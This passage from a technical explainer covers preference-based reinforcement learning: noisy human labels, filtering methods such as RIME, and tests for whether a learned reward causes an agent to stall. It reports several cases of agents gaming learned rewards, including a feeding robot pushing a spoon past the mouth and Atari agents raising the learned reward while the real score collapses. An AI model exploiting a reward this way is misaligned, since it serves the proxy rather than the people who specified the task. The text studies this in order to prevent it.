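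Lee and colleagues used the teachers to test two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four simulated tasks: walking with a two-legged robot, walking with a four-legged robot, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into place with a robot arm. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' training loop. PEBBLE has the agent explore before it receives any labels, and rescores all past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers.

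Lee and colleagues published these results as graphs and described them cautiously, but later papers make stronger claims. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites B-Pref as evidence that 10% wrong labels can "dramatically degrade" performance, and singles out the Mistake teacher as especially harmful. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, some existing methods lose up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets at error rates of up to 20%. That figure is the worst case, and the paper reporting it proposes a competing method.

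Uniform noise would do little lasting harm if labels were unlimited, but the walking-robot tasks in B-Pref used at most 2,000. With 10% noise, up to 200 of those would be wrong, many of them on pairs that the model would otherwise have ranked correctly. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.95 for the chosen clip instead of 1. It barely helped on the two-legged robot with the Mistake teacher. Smoothing weakens the effect of every label, right or wrong, so it shrinks the score differences further, whereas Christiano and colleagues' correction accounts for the shrinkage that noise causes.

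B-Pref is a poor test of whether label errors make an agent stall, partly because its designers chose tasks whose true reward guides the agent at every step, to keep exploration problems out of the results.

The good-or-bad version has a different weakness. For each label, Kim and colleagues picked one of the five flaws at random, which altered 16% of labels at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher one. An altered label isn't always a reversed one, because some became half-good and others were dropped, so these percentages can't be compared directly with a 10% Mistake teacher. The Stochastic teacher is also much noisier than its setting suggests. It calls a clip with score $S$ good with probability

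$$\sigma\big(\beta(S - 0.5)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is 1 at the lower noise level. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, even a perfect clip gets the label "good" only 62% of the time. This teacher's answers are close to coin tosses, and they probably account for about half of the altered labels at the lower level. Grouping similar users still mostly gave the best results at both levels.

### Collecting labels with errors in mind

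An "I can't tell" button is easy to add and likely to help. When people have to choose between two nearly equal states, their answer is close to random, but training on it still pushes the model's scores for the two states apart. Skipping the question keeps that answer out of the training data. In their simulated comparisons, Metz and colleagues excluded any pair of clips whose rewards differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation.

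An "equal" button keeps more information. The answer counts as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together and makes a difference that people can't see less likely to become a false maximum. In B-Pref, the Skip and Equal teachers both produced better results than the Oracle on the four-legged robot, even though the Oracle always named the better clip. But the simulated teacher calls a tie only when the true totals are close, while a person may also press "equal" because the photo is unclear or because they are tired. The model then scores the two sides too similarly when the difference matters. Separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell" would avoid some of these errors.

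On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues also got better results by asking about pairs where the reward model was uncertain than by picking pairs at random, even though the Equal teacher marked more of the uncertain pairs as ties. The teachers were simulated, however. Real people may make more mistakes on those uncertain pairs, and without an "equal" button they would have to guess.

Anyone with a fixed labeling budget also has to choose between labeling more pairs and labeling the same pairs again. At 25% noise, 500 labels could cover 500 pairs once, with about 125 in the wrong order, or 100 pairs five times, with about 10 in the wrong order after a majority vote. New pairs are usually the better choice if the model can average errors over similar states, because they also cover parts of the task that nobody has judged. Repeats are better for a few pairs that matter a lot, such as those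 around the state where an agent has stopped.

The engineer can also have a second person label a sample, perhaps 100 pairs, to estimate the error rate. If the two people agree on 82 of them, that would suggest each is wrong about 10% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. To find mistakes that people share, the engineer can add a few questions with known answers, such as a photo of an open microwave and a shut cabinet next to one of an open cabinet and a shut microwave. If most people get that question wrong, the instructions need rewriting.

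## Cleaning the labels before or while fitting the reward

An engineer who knows how often labels are wrong can cancel the errors on average without finding any of them. Suppose people mark each step of an attempt as good or bad, the agent receives 1 or 0 accordingly, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. A good step then earns 0.75 on average and a bad step 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the two recorded rewards with values that restore the right averages. For an error rate $e$ below one half, they are

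$$1 \to \frac{1-e}{1-2e}, \qquad 0 \to \frac{-e}{1-2e}$$

If 25% of the labels are wrong, a label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. A good step then earns, on average, 0.75 · 1.5 − 0.25 · 0.5 = 1, and a bad step earns 0.25 · 1.5 − 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.

This is the same as doubling every reward and subtracting 0.5, so it adds no information and doesn't change which steps look better. The subtraction is the useful part because, without it, a bad step earns 0.25 on average and an agent can collect reward by wandering until time runs out.

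If the engineer assumes an error rate of 25% and the real rate is 40%, good steps average 0.7 and bad steps 0.3, so the agent can again collect reward by wandering. If the real rate is 10%, the averages are 1.3 and −0.3. Good steps average more than bad ones as long as the assumed and real rates are both below one half. But assuming a single rate also makes equally good steps receive different rewards when some are harder to judge. A good step that people judge with 10% errors averages 1.3, while one they judge with 40% errors averages 0.7, so the agent learns to prefer behaviour that is easy to judge.

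The same two numbers work for comparisons. The engineer takes 1.5 times the loss for the recorded answer and subtracts 0.5 times the loss for the opposite answer. If the model gives the better clip a 90% chance of being preferred, a correct label pushes the score difference up with strength 0.6, and a wrong one pushes it down with strength 1.4. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the average push is 0.75 · 0.6 − 0.25 · 1.4 = 0.1, the same as a correct label gives under the ordinary loss. rDPO, a method for training language models, makes this correction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) objects that rDPO assumes the same error rate for every pair.

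### Giving surprising labels less weight

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer, and $\varepsilon$ the estimated chance that this particular label is wrong. Their loss is

$$-\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.05, this would be the correction Christiano and colleagues used. If the model gives a label a probability of only 10%, the ordinary loss pushes the model toward that label with strength 0.9. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the push drops to 0.15, and at 0.5 it disappears. At 0.8 it is about 0.07 in the opposite direction, so training treats the label as reversed.

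Estimating $\varepsilon$ is difficult because when a label contradicts the model, either one could be wrong, and a flexible enough error estimate could treat any label as a mistake. Xu and colleagues limit this by computing $\varepsilon$ from six numbers: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, of their predictability under the language model, and of their reward scores. They also fit the error estimate early, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. But four of the six numbers come from the model in training, so its mistakes can affect the estimate of which labels are wrong.

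Simpler losses don't estimate an error rate. One replaces $-\ln p$ with $1-p$, the mean absolute error, which can never exceed 1. The push becomes $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. On a pair that the model scores at 90% to 10%, an expected click and an unexpected one both push with strength 0.09, so one wrong click cancels one correct click, instead of nine as with $-\ln p$. But a correct label that is unexpected also has little effect. A compromise called t-CE keeps the first few terms of the series for $-\ln p$. With four terms, the unexpected click pushes with strength 0.31.

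Cheng and colleagues compared these losses, using PEBBLE as the underlying method, on labels from the Mistake teacher at a 30% error rate. They also tested label smoothing, a filter called ADT that drops the labels with the largest loss, and their own filter, RIME. Results are given as return (the total true reward per attempt, at most 1,000) for the walking tasks and as success rates for the robot arm tasks.

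| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Results varied widely between runs, especially for hammering, but the two filters had the highest averages on every task. ADT had an advantage because the researchers let it drop at most 30% of the labels, which was the true error rate, and an engineer would have to guess that rate outside simulation.

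### Dropping and reversing labels

Each time RIME updates the reward model, it sorts the labels into three groups by their ordinary loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label. It trains on labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, and reverses those above an upper threshold before training on them. It leaves out the rest until the next update, when it sorts all the labels again. The upper threshold is $3\ln 10$, about 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only when the model gives it a probability below 0.1%.

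The lower threshold rests on a short argument. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, correct answers get a probability of at least 61% and wrong ones at most 39%, so any label with a loss below about 0.93 must be correct.

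The loss on the correct labels is unknown, so RIME uses the largest loss among the labels it trained on at the previous update. It adds an allowance because the agent's behaviour keeps changing, and even correct labels about new behaviour can look implausible to the model. This allowance shrinks from three standard deviations of the losses to one. The threshold settled at 0.97 on two-legged walking and 0.71 on pressing a button, which admits labels that the model gives a probability of at least 38% and 49%, respectively. By the end of the button task, RIME was therefore training almost entirely on labels that agreed with the model.

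A filter like this depends on the reward model's accuracy, and a new reward model's predictions are random. Cheng and colleagues therefore pretrain the reward model in RIME. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, the agent earns reward for reaching states far from those it has visited, and the reward model learns to predict this reward. The agent then keeps more of what it learned when it switches to the reward learned from human labels, and the filter starts with better than random predictions.

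On two-legged walking with 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE's return was 431. The warm start alone raised it to 483, the thresholds alone to 457, and both together to 741. On the button task, the thresholds alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80%.

RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks, averaged over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs each. RIME succeeded 86% of the time at pressing the button, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and 52% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19%. On the sixth task, running with the simulated robot HalfCheetah, both methods scored about 600. RIME still needed many labels. With 30% errors, doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised success on the button task from 39% to 80%. More labels helped less at higher error rates. With 45% errors, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised return on two-legged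 walking only from 164 to 313.

RIME did better with real people than this would suggest. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 comparisons per method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They didn't know which clips came from RIME and which from PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Perhaps the students' errors fell mostly on close pairs, where they do less damage than the Mistake teacher's errors. Some students may also have preferred a different kind of backflip from the one the experts' function rewarded.

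### Keeping track of who answered

RIME treats each label separately, even if the same person gave a hundred bad ones. When the labels carry names, a method can estimate how reliable each person is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ between −1 and 1 and change the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

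If clip A scores 2.2 higher than the other clip, someone with a trust value of 1 should prefer A 90% of the time, someone at 0 half the time, and someone at −1 only 10% of the time. Training fits the trust values together with the reward, so labels from a person who clicks at random have almost no influence, and labels from a person who consistently chooses the worse clip count as evidence for the opposite choice. People don't need to label the same pairs.

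The labels still fit a reward and its opposite equally well, because the formula gives the same probabilities if every score and every trust value changes sign. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with all scores at zero and everyone equally trusted, which makes the first update a majority vote. In tests with synthetic data, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs when three labellers were reliable and one always reversed the answer, but in none of 200 runs when one was reliable and three reversed. When training started from large random scores instead, it found the right reward in only 36% of runs, even with the reliable majority.

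The trained agents also performed better. When one of the four labellers reversed its answers, they succeeded at the sweeping task about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with RIME, while PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. On HalfCheetah, return was about 800, compared with 570 for RIME. The differences were smaller when the fourth labeller answered at random instead.

A person who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a test with five labellers and 500 comparisons, return on two-legged walking was 533 with two reliable people, two who guessed and one who reversed every answer. Replacing the one who reversed with a third guesser cut it to 263. But people who reverse every answer are probably rare outside simulation, though someone might confuse the two buttons for a whole session. A single trust value also can't represent a person who misses one instruction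 and is therefore wrong about some pairs and right about the rest.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, don't need names. They train four reward models side by side and a small network that decides how much each of them counts for a given clip. If that network gives weight $g_k$ to model $k$, the reward for a step is

$$r = g_1 r_1 + g_2 r_2 + g_3 r_3 + g_4 r_4$$

so one model could specialise in how steadily a robot moves and another in how fast it goes. The researchers tested this on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, with labels from 100 people for the walking and running tasks. The average score there was 84, compared with 77 for the same design with a single reward model. When they reversed another 30% of the labels, the mixture kept 88% of its score and the single model 74%. On five robot arm tasks, with labels from ten people, the averages were almost equal, at 75% and 73%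 success.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between people's criteria. That explains at most part of it, because the weights depend on the clip and not on who judged it. If two people disagree about the same pair of clips, the mixture still gives each clip a single score. It can, however, apply different standards to different kinds of clip. Some of the improvement may also come from four models having more adjustable numbers than one.

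### Errors the model has already learned

RIME treats disagreement with the model as evidence that a label is wrong, which works while the model is mostly right. Suppose five people compare positions 3 and 4 in the corridor, and four of them wrongly say that position 3 is closer to the goal. A model fitted to these answers gives position 3 a probability of 80%. The four wrong labels have a loss of 0.22 each, and the correct one has a loss of 1.61. With either of the thresholds RIME settled on, it keeps the four errors and drops the correct label. The next fit uses only answers in favour of position 3, so the score difference grows. If it passes 6.9, RIME reverses the correct label, and all five labels then favour the false maximum.

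The trust values share this weakness because they measure how well a person agrees with the current reward. Xu and colleagues' error estimate shares it too. Answers about similar pairs can correct the model, unless people make the same mistake on those pairs.

Filtering can also hurt when the labels are fairly good. Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME to fixed data and found that it scored slightly below an ordinary reward model without a filter on three of their five robot arm tasks. They think the labels it dropped were mostly close calls, which are informative because they show where one behaviour becomes better than another.

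Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on structured noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on what the two clips show. They used three walking and running tasks and three robot arm tasks, made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong, and ran each combination five times. The table gives average returns under RIME on the walking and running tasks.

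| Noise | Where the wrong labels fall | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong | Two-legged walking, 40% wrong | Four-legged walking, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere | 652 | 309 | 120 | 102 |
| Distance | Clips with similar states and actions | 585 | 270 | 360 | 89 |
| VAE | Clips that look similar after a neural network compresses them | 601 | 212 | 94 | 130 |
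| Magnitude | Clips that differ in motor force | 642 | 114 | 271 | 107 |
| Margin | Clips with nearly equal learned rewards | 550 | 2 | 113 | 120 |
| Distance hybrid | Distance and margin combined | 562 | 0.04 | 170 | 91 |
| VAE hybrid | VAE and margin combined | 569 | 251 | 84 | 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | Magnitude and margin combined | 522 | 79 | 90 | 58 |
| Adversarial | Wrong answers that the model finds most plausible | 565 | 26 | 217 | 79 |

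The effect is clearest on HalfCheetah, where RIME at 40% errors still learned to run fairly well with uniform noise but didn't learn at all when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model couldn't separate. The four-legged robot failed with every kind of noise at that rate, so the small differences there mean little. On two-legged walking, some structured errors did less harm than uniform ones. At 10% errors, where every task was still learnable, structured noise gave a lower average than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, though many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The magnitude hybrid probably looks worse than it should, because the researchers tried several ways of weighting its two parts and chose one for each task and error rate.

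On the robot arm tasks, margin noise at 40% was also much worse than uniform noise. The return for pressing a button was 1,238 with uniform noise, 68 with margin noise and 2,907 with magnitude noise, which on these tasks depended on how far the gripper moved. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect magnitude errors because they follow a visible pattern, such as large movements.

They also tested three methods that have no filter on eight of the nine kinds of noise, leaving out the adversarial one: PEBBLE; RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where several reward models disagree; and SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs. On HalfCheetah, one of the three had the highest average in 26 of 32 combinations of noise and error rate. With 40% margin noise, the three methods had returns between 171 and 211, while RIME had 2. With the distance hybrid, PEBBLE got 280 and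 RIME 0.04. This is what one would expect if RIME had kept the errors and dropped the labels that contradicted them.

The result doesn't hold for every task. RIME had the highest average in half the combinations on two-legged walking and in 23 of 32 on four-legged walking. SURF was usually the weakest method on HalfCheetah, possibly because the extra labels inherit the reward model's errors.

### When errors on similar pairs do harm

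Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with Qwen 2.5 VL, a language model that can read images, and asked it which of two pictures was closer to the goal. It could answer that it was unsure, and the researchers didn't use those answers. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the smallest version of the model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time. The agent still reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same rate of uniform errors got −2,237. (Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better.)

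Most of the wrong answers were about nearly identical images, such as two poles leaning at almost the same angle in opposite directions. If the model guessed on such pairs and was always right on the others, an overall error rate of 45.8% would mean that about 92% of its answers were guesses and 8% were reliable. The agent would then need roughly 12 times as many labels as with a perfect teacher. With uniform noise at the same rate, it would need about 140 times as many, based on the formula $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate.

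The guesses also do little damage. A wrong label raises one image's score and lowers the other's, but the same function scores both, so these changes nearly cancel when the images are almost identical.

Language models' labeling errors are not always less harmful than uniform random errors. Two larger versions of Qwen, wrong 7% and 0.8% of the time, led to returns of −158 and −46, while random errors at the same rates led to −22 and −23. Each larger version was run only once, so the difference may be chance. On the harder task of moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, no version gave labels good enough to solve the task. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated it as outside the picture.

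Margin noise puts wrong labels on pairs that the reward model scores nearly equally, whereas the CartPole errors fall on pairs that are hard for the labeler to tell apart. Early in training, the pairs with nearly equal scores can include a fall and a good stride. Because the two clips can look completely different, a wrong label's effects on their scores don't cancel. Margin noise also makes every label on the selected pairs wrong, whereas a labeler who guesses is right half the time. RIME can't catch these errors either. When the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, either label has a loss of 0.69, which is below both of the thresholds RIME settled on, so the wrong labels go into training. Once the model has learned them, it begins to give correct labels on similar clips a low probability.

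Wrong labels can do harm even when the two clips really are similar. At 40% noise, distance noise did less harm than uniform noise on two-legged walking, but on hammering, 10% distance noise cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378. Two clips of a hammering arm may be almost the same in every measurement even though only one shows the hammer touching its target. In the corridor, wrong answers about positions 3 and 4 alone can stop the agent.

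If the engineer knows that errors fall on similar clips, the filter can use similarity instead of the model's predictions. Li and colleagues tried this on two-legged walking with distance noise. They removed the most similar pairs, matching the share removed to the known error rate, and beat ordinary RIME at every error rate. When the rate was unknown, they trained on only the less similar half of the pairs, which still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. In a hammering task, the same rule could remove the comparisons that show whether the hammer has made contact.

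## Finding out whether the learned reward is what holds the agent back

When an agent stops improving, the obvious first check is how accurately the reward model predicts labels it was not trained on. Low accuracy is hard to interpret because if a quarter of those labels are wrong at random, even the true reward would predict only 75% of them.

A high count can also be misleading. In the corridor, the learned reward orders 19 of the 21 pairs of positions correctly, but the agent can still stop at position 3. The held-back labels also contain the same mistakes as the training labels. If four in five people wrongly think position 3 is closer to the goal than position 4, a reward that repeats their mistake predicts 80% of the answers about that pair, while the true reward predicts 20%.

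### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

More labels don't necessarily help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this with an example of four options, which could be four photos of the kitchen. Suppose that, at this stage of the task, the true reward is −1 for an open microwave and 0.1 for a gripper on the cabinet handle.

| Photo | Microwave | Gripper on handle | True score |
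|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Open | No | −1 |
| C | Shut | No | 0 |
| D | Shut | Yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B 999 times and B with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the one person who compares B with C has a 27% chance of picking B. If they do, the only label about the microwave favours leaving it open, so the fitted reward gives an open microwave a positive score. The top-scoring photo is then A or B, and either is at least 1 point worse than D.

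More comparisons of A with B can't correct this, because the microwave is open in both. The proof shows that the average loss stays above 0.1 points for any number of comparisons over 500. A test set with the same mix of pairs would include the microwave question in only one pair in a thousand, so the mistake would hardly affect accuracy.

Training makes rare mistakes in the learned reward common, because the agent looks for whatever scores highest. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a robotics case in which a visual reward model's overall test results did not reveal its poor performance on the cases that optimisation makes more frequent.

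### High accuracy, useless behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how large the gap between a learned reward's accuracy and the agent's behaviour can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took an agent trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, producing 324 attempts of widely varying quality. They labelled all 52,326 pairs without errors according to the true reward, fitted a reward to the labels, and trained a new agent on it.

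| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Learned reward earned by the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward earned by the agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |

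In most of the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was correlated with a better result. The fitted reward kept rising beyond the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the recordings of the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the arm learned to fold up and spin much faster than it had in any recording.

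Label errors made this worse without lowering test accuracy. When a simulated person got 2.9% of the labels wrong, mostly on close pairs, success fell sharply, but test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

An engineer can repeat the check in the last two rows of the table by comparing the learned reward for the failing agent with that for a successful attempt. If the failing agent gets more, better exploration won't help. On HalfCheetah with the largest set of labels, Tien and colleagues found that the agent trained on the true reward got 816 points under the learned reward, while the agent trained on the learned reward got only 191. They therefore blamed the reinforcement learning rather than the reward.

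This check needs only one successful attempt, which a person could produce by steering the robot. The engineer has to add up the rewards with the same discount factor and time limit as in training. In the corridor, for example, whether walking to the goal earns more than staying at position 3 depends on the discount factor.

### Rewards that have gone stale

A learned reward becomes unreliable when the agent starts behaving in ways the labels don't cover. The simplest example is the Pong agent that learned to volley endlessly. Its labels all came from the start of training, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that its reward captured only part of the game's score. An untrained agent rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed it scoring very little.

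In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested what happens when a good learned reward stops changing. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of an expert playing and up to 6,800 comparisons each, collected throughout training. They then froze the learned reward from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. It found ways to raise the learned reward dramatically while the game score collapsed. In the original runs, the labeller could mark such behaviour as worse as soon as it became common.

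A frozen reward can also fail when a new agent is trained on it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) varied how long a HalfCheetah agent trained while they collected a fixed number of comparisons. Longer training improved that agent, but new agents trained on its final reward did worse. The clips from the longest runs showed mostly good running, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned little about getting from random movement to running. Restarting a stalled agent on its latest saved reward can therefore add a second problem to the one that stalled it.

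The length of the new run matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents on corrected rewards in several simulated environments, and the agents did nearly as well as possible. But in one environment, a glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than it had during reward correction.

### Plotting progress beside the learned reward

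The easiest test is to plot the learned reward for each attempt alongside the distance to the goal, such as how far the cabinet door still has to move.

If the learned reward rises while the distance to the goal stays the same or grows, the agent is improving at something other than the task. Label errors can cause this, and so can ending the attempt when the agent reaches the goal, which cuts off further reward. A stale reward is more likely if reward and distance improved together at first and diverged later, especially after labelling slowed down. Poor exploration is more likely if both stay flat and the few attempts that got closest to the goal also received the most learned reward.

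The curve for the learned reward can be misleading because the reward's scale changes during training. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs every 100,000 steps, so 10 points early in training didn't mean the same as 10 points later. To avoid this problem, the engineer can save the agent's attempts from each stage of training and score them all with the current learned reward.

### Relabelling the states where the agent settles

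Next, people should be asked to compare the states where the agent ends up with states closer to the goal. If the agent has never got closer, someone has to set up those states by hand. Each pair needs several answers so that a majority vote can correct random mistakes.

If the majority of the new answers contradicts the learned reward, the old labels on similar pairs can help explain why. If those labels favoured the state where the agent settled, they were probably wrong. If there are hardly any, either the reward is out of date or nobody ever collected the labels needed to learn it. If the new answers and the learned reward both rank the goal first, poor exploration is the most likely cause of the stall, though the agent may still lose reward by finishing.

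The instructions for relabelling have to be explicit about the goal, or the same labellers will probably give the same answers again. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors were supposed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

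After refitting the reward to the new labels, the engineer can resume training the agent. If the agent then starts improving again, the old reward was at least part of what held it back.

### Replacing the reward, then the labels

In a simulation with a known true reward, the engineer can train the same agent on that reward, changing nothing else. Lee and colleagues report their walking-task results this way, dividing the return of the agent trained on labels by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. A ratio of 0.4 means the agent trained on labels earned 40% of the return that the same algorithm earned with the true reward.

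Even if the agent also fails on the true reward, the labels could still be bad. A true reward given only for an open cabinet doesn't guide the arm towards opening it, whereas a reward fitted to good labels might lead the arm to the handle. Christiano and colleagues say their method did well on Enduro because random exploration rarely gets the car past other cars, but the human labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking.

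An agent can also get stuck on a true reward that does give guidance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified language model. In the simplest version, training raises the preference for an answer at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a mediocre answer has probability 0.2 and reward 0.5, the best answer has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The average reward is then 0.101, and the push towards the mediocre answer is

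$$0.2 \cdot (0.5 - 0.101) \approx 0.08$$

compared with 0.0009 for the best one. The model therefore shifts towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A learned reward that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low would speed up training, so a label error can occasionally help.

The second replacement keeps the learned reward but has a program answer the questions correctly, using the true reward. The number of labels and the times at which they arrive should match the human run. Torne and colleagues ran a noise-free control of this kind for Human Guided Exploration. Together, the three runs narrow down the cause:

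| True reward | Clean simulated labels | Human labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | Label errors, or people who want something other than the true reward |
| Works | Fails | Fails | A stale reward, too few labels, or a reward model that can't express the task |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Label errors, on a task where the true reward guides exploration badly |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Poor exploration or a badly tuned algorithm, possibly with label errors as well |

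The test in the second row spreads the same number of clean labels over all of training, which shows whether the reward was stale. If the agent still fails, comparisons may not carry enough information. Preferring 100 points to 10 produces the same label as preferring 11 to 10. On Seaquest, a submarine game, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 500 with clean labels and 12,400 with the true reward. One reason they gave is that the labels didn't show how many more points a player gets for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the agent with the true reward got feedback on every step and the labels covered less than 1% of them.

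For the first row, the engineer can reverse some of the clean labels at random to imitate human mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues did this after comparing human labels with simulated ones. Human labels gave similar results in most games, better results in one, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Their contractors had mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. Random errors at that rate significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most other games.

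The labellers' preferences also affected how the agents played. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. Removing random labelling mistakes wouldn't fix this mismatch between the labellers' preferences and the score. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers compared learned rewards with game scores using only one human-labelled run per game.

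### Starting past the false maximum

The last test starts some attempts past the point where the agent gets stuck, for example with the cabinet already partly open. *RICE* (2024) restarts training from a mix of states to get agents past bottlenecks, though not to test learned rewards.

If half the attempts start at position 4 and half at position 0, the results can show whether the agent stalls because of poor exploration or because of the learned reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent reaches the goal from position 4, learns its value, and then also reaches it from position 0, so the problem was poor exploration. At 0.5, it reaches the goal from position 4 but still stops at position 3 when it starts from 0, because the learned reward makes stopping the better choice. Relabelling positions 3 and 4 can then show whether old mistakes or missing labels are to blame. Starts at position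 4 alone would not distinguish the two cases, since the agent reaches the goal from there in both.

An agent that won't finish even from position 5 may have a goal that scores too low or ends the attempt.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Most real tasks have no true reward to train on, so neither replacement run is possible. The engineer could try both runs on a similar simulated task, but the simulated labels may be wrong on different pairs than real people's labels are.

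The other tests compare the learned reward with more human judgement. Relabelling can expose slips and missing labels, but not a misunderstanding that the new labellers share. It also can't show which labels are errors if half the new labellers want a fast robot and half want a gentle one. The plot needs a goal that someone can measure. Nobody can measure how close an attempt is to a good backflip, so a person has to watch the attempts.

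A flawed reward can still produce a good policy, so finding a flaw doesn't prove that it caused the stall. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model for a simple grid world that gave distorted scores when a second goal block appeared, but still trained a good policy. The engineer has to correct the flaw and see whether the agent starts improving again. Even if it does, the new reward may be accurate only for the states this agent visits, as it was for McKinney and colleagues' runners.

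## Optimising the learned reward cautiously

Some wrong labels remain after any cleaning, and the engineer often can't tell which ones. The engineer can still train on the learned reward by using a conservative objective, which relies on that reward less where it is probably wrong. Such an objective either lowers the learned reward where it may be wrong or limits how far the policy may move to raise it.

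### Combining several reward models

An engineer can guess where a learned reward is wrong by fitting an ensemble of reward models to the same labels and seeing where their scores differ. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the labels in a different order. The models tend to agree on states similar to those people have judged and to disagree on the rest.

The agent still needs a single reward. The simplest choice is the mean of the $k$ models' scores,

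$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$$

A more cautious choice is the minimum, $\min_i r_i$. The engineer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty:

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The sum divided by $k$ is the variance of the scores. The table compares the three objectives for five models and a penalty weight of 0.5.

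| State | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
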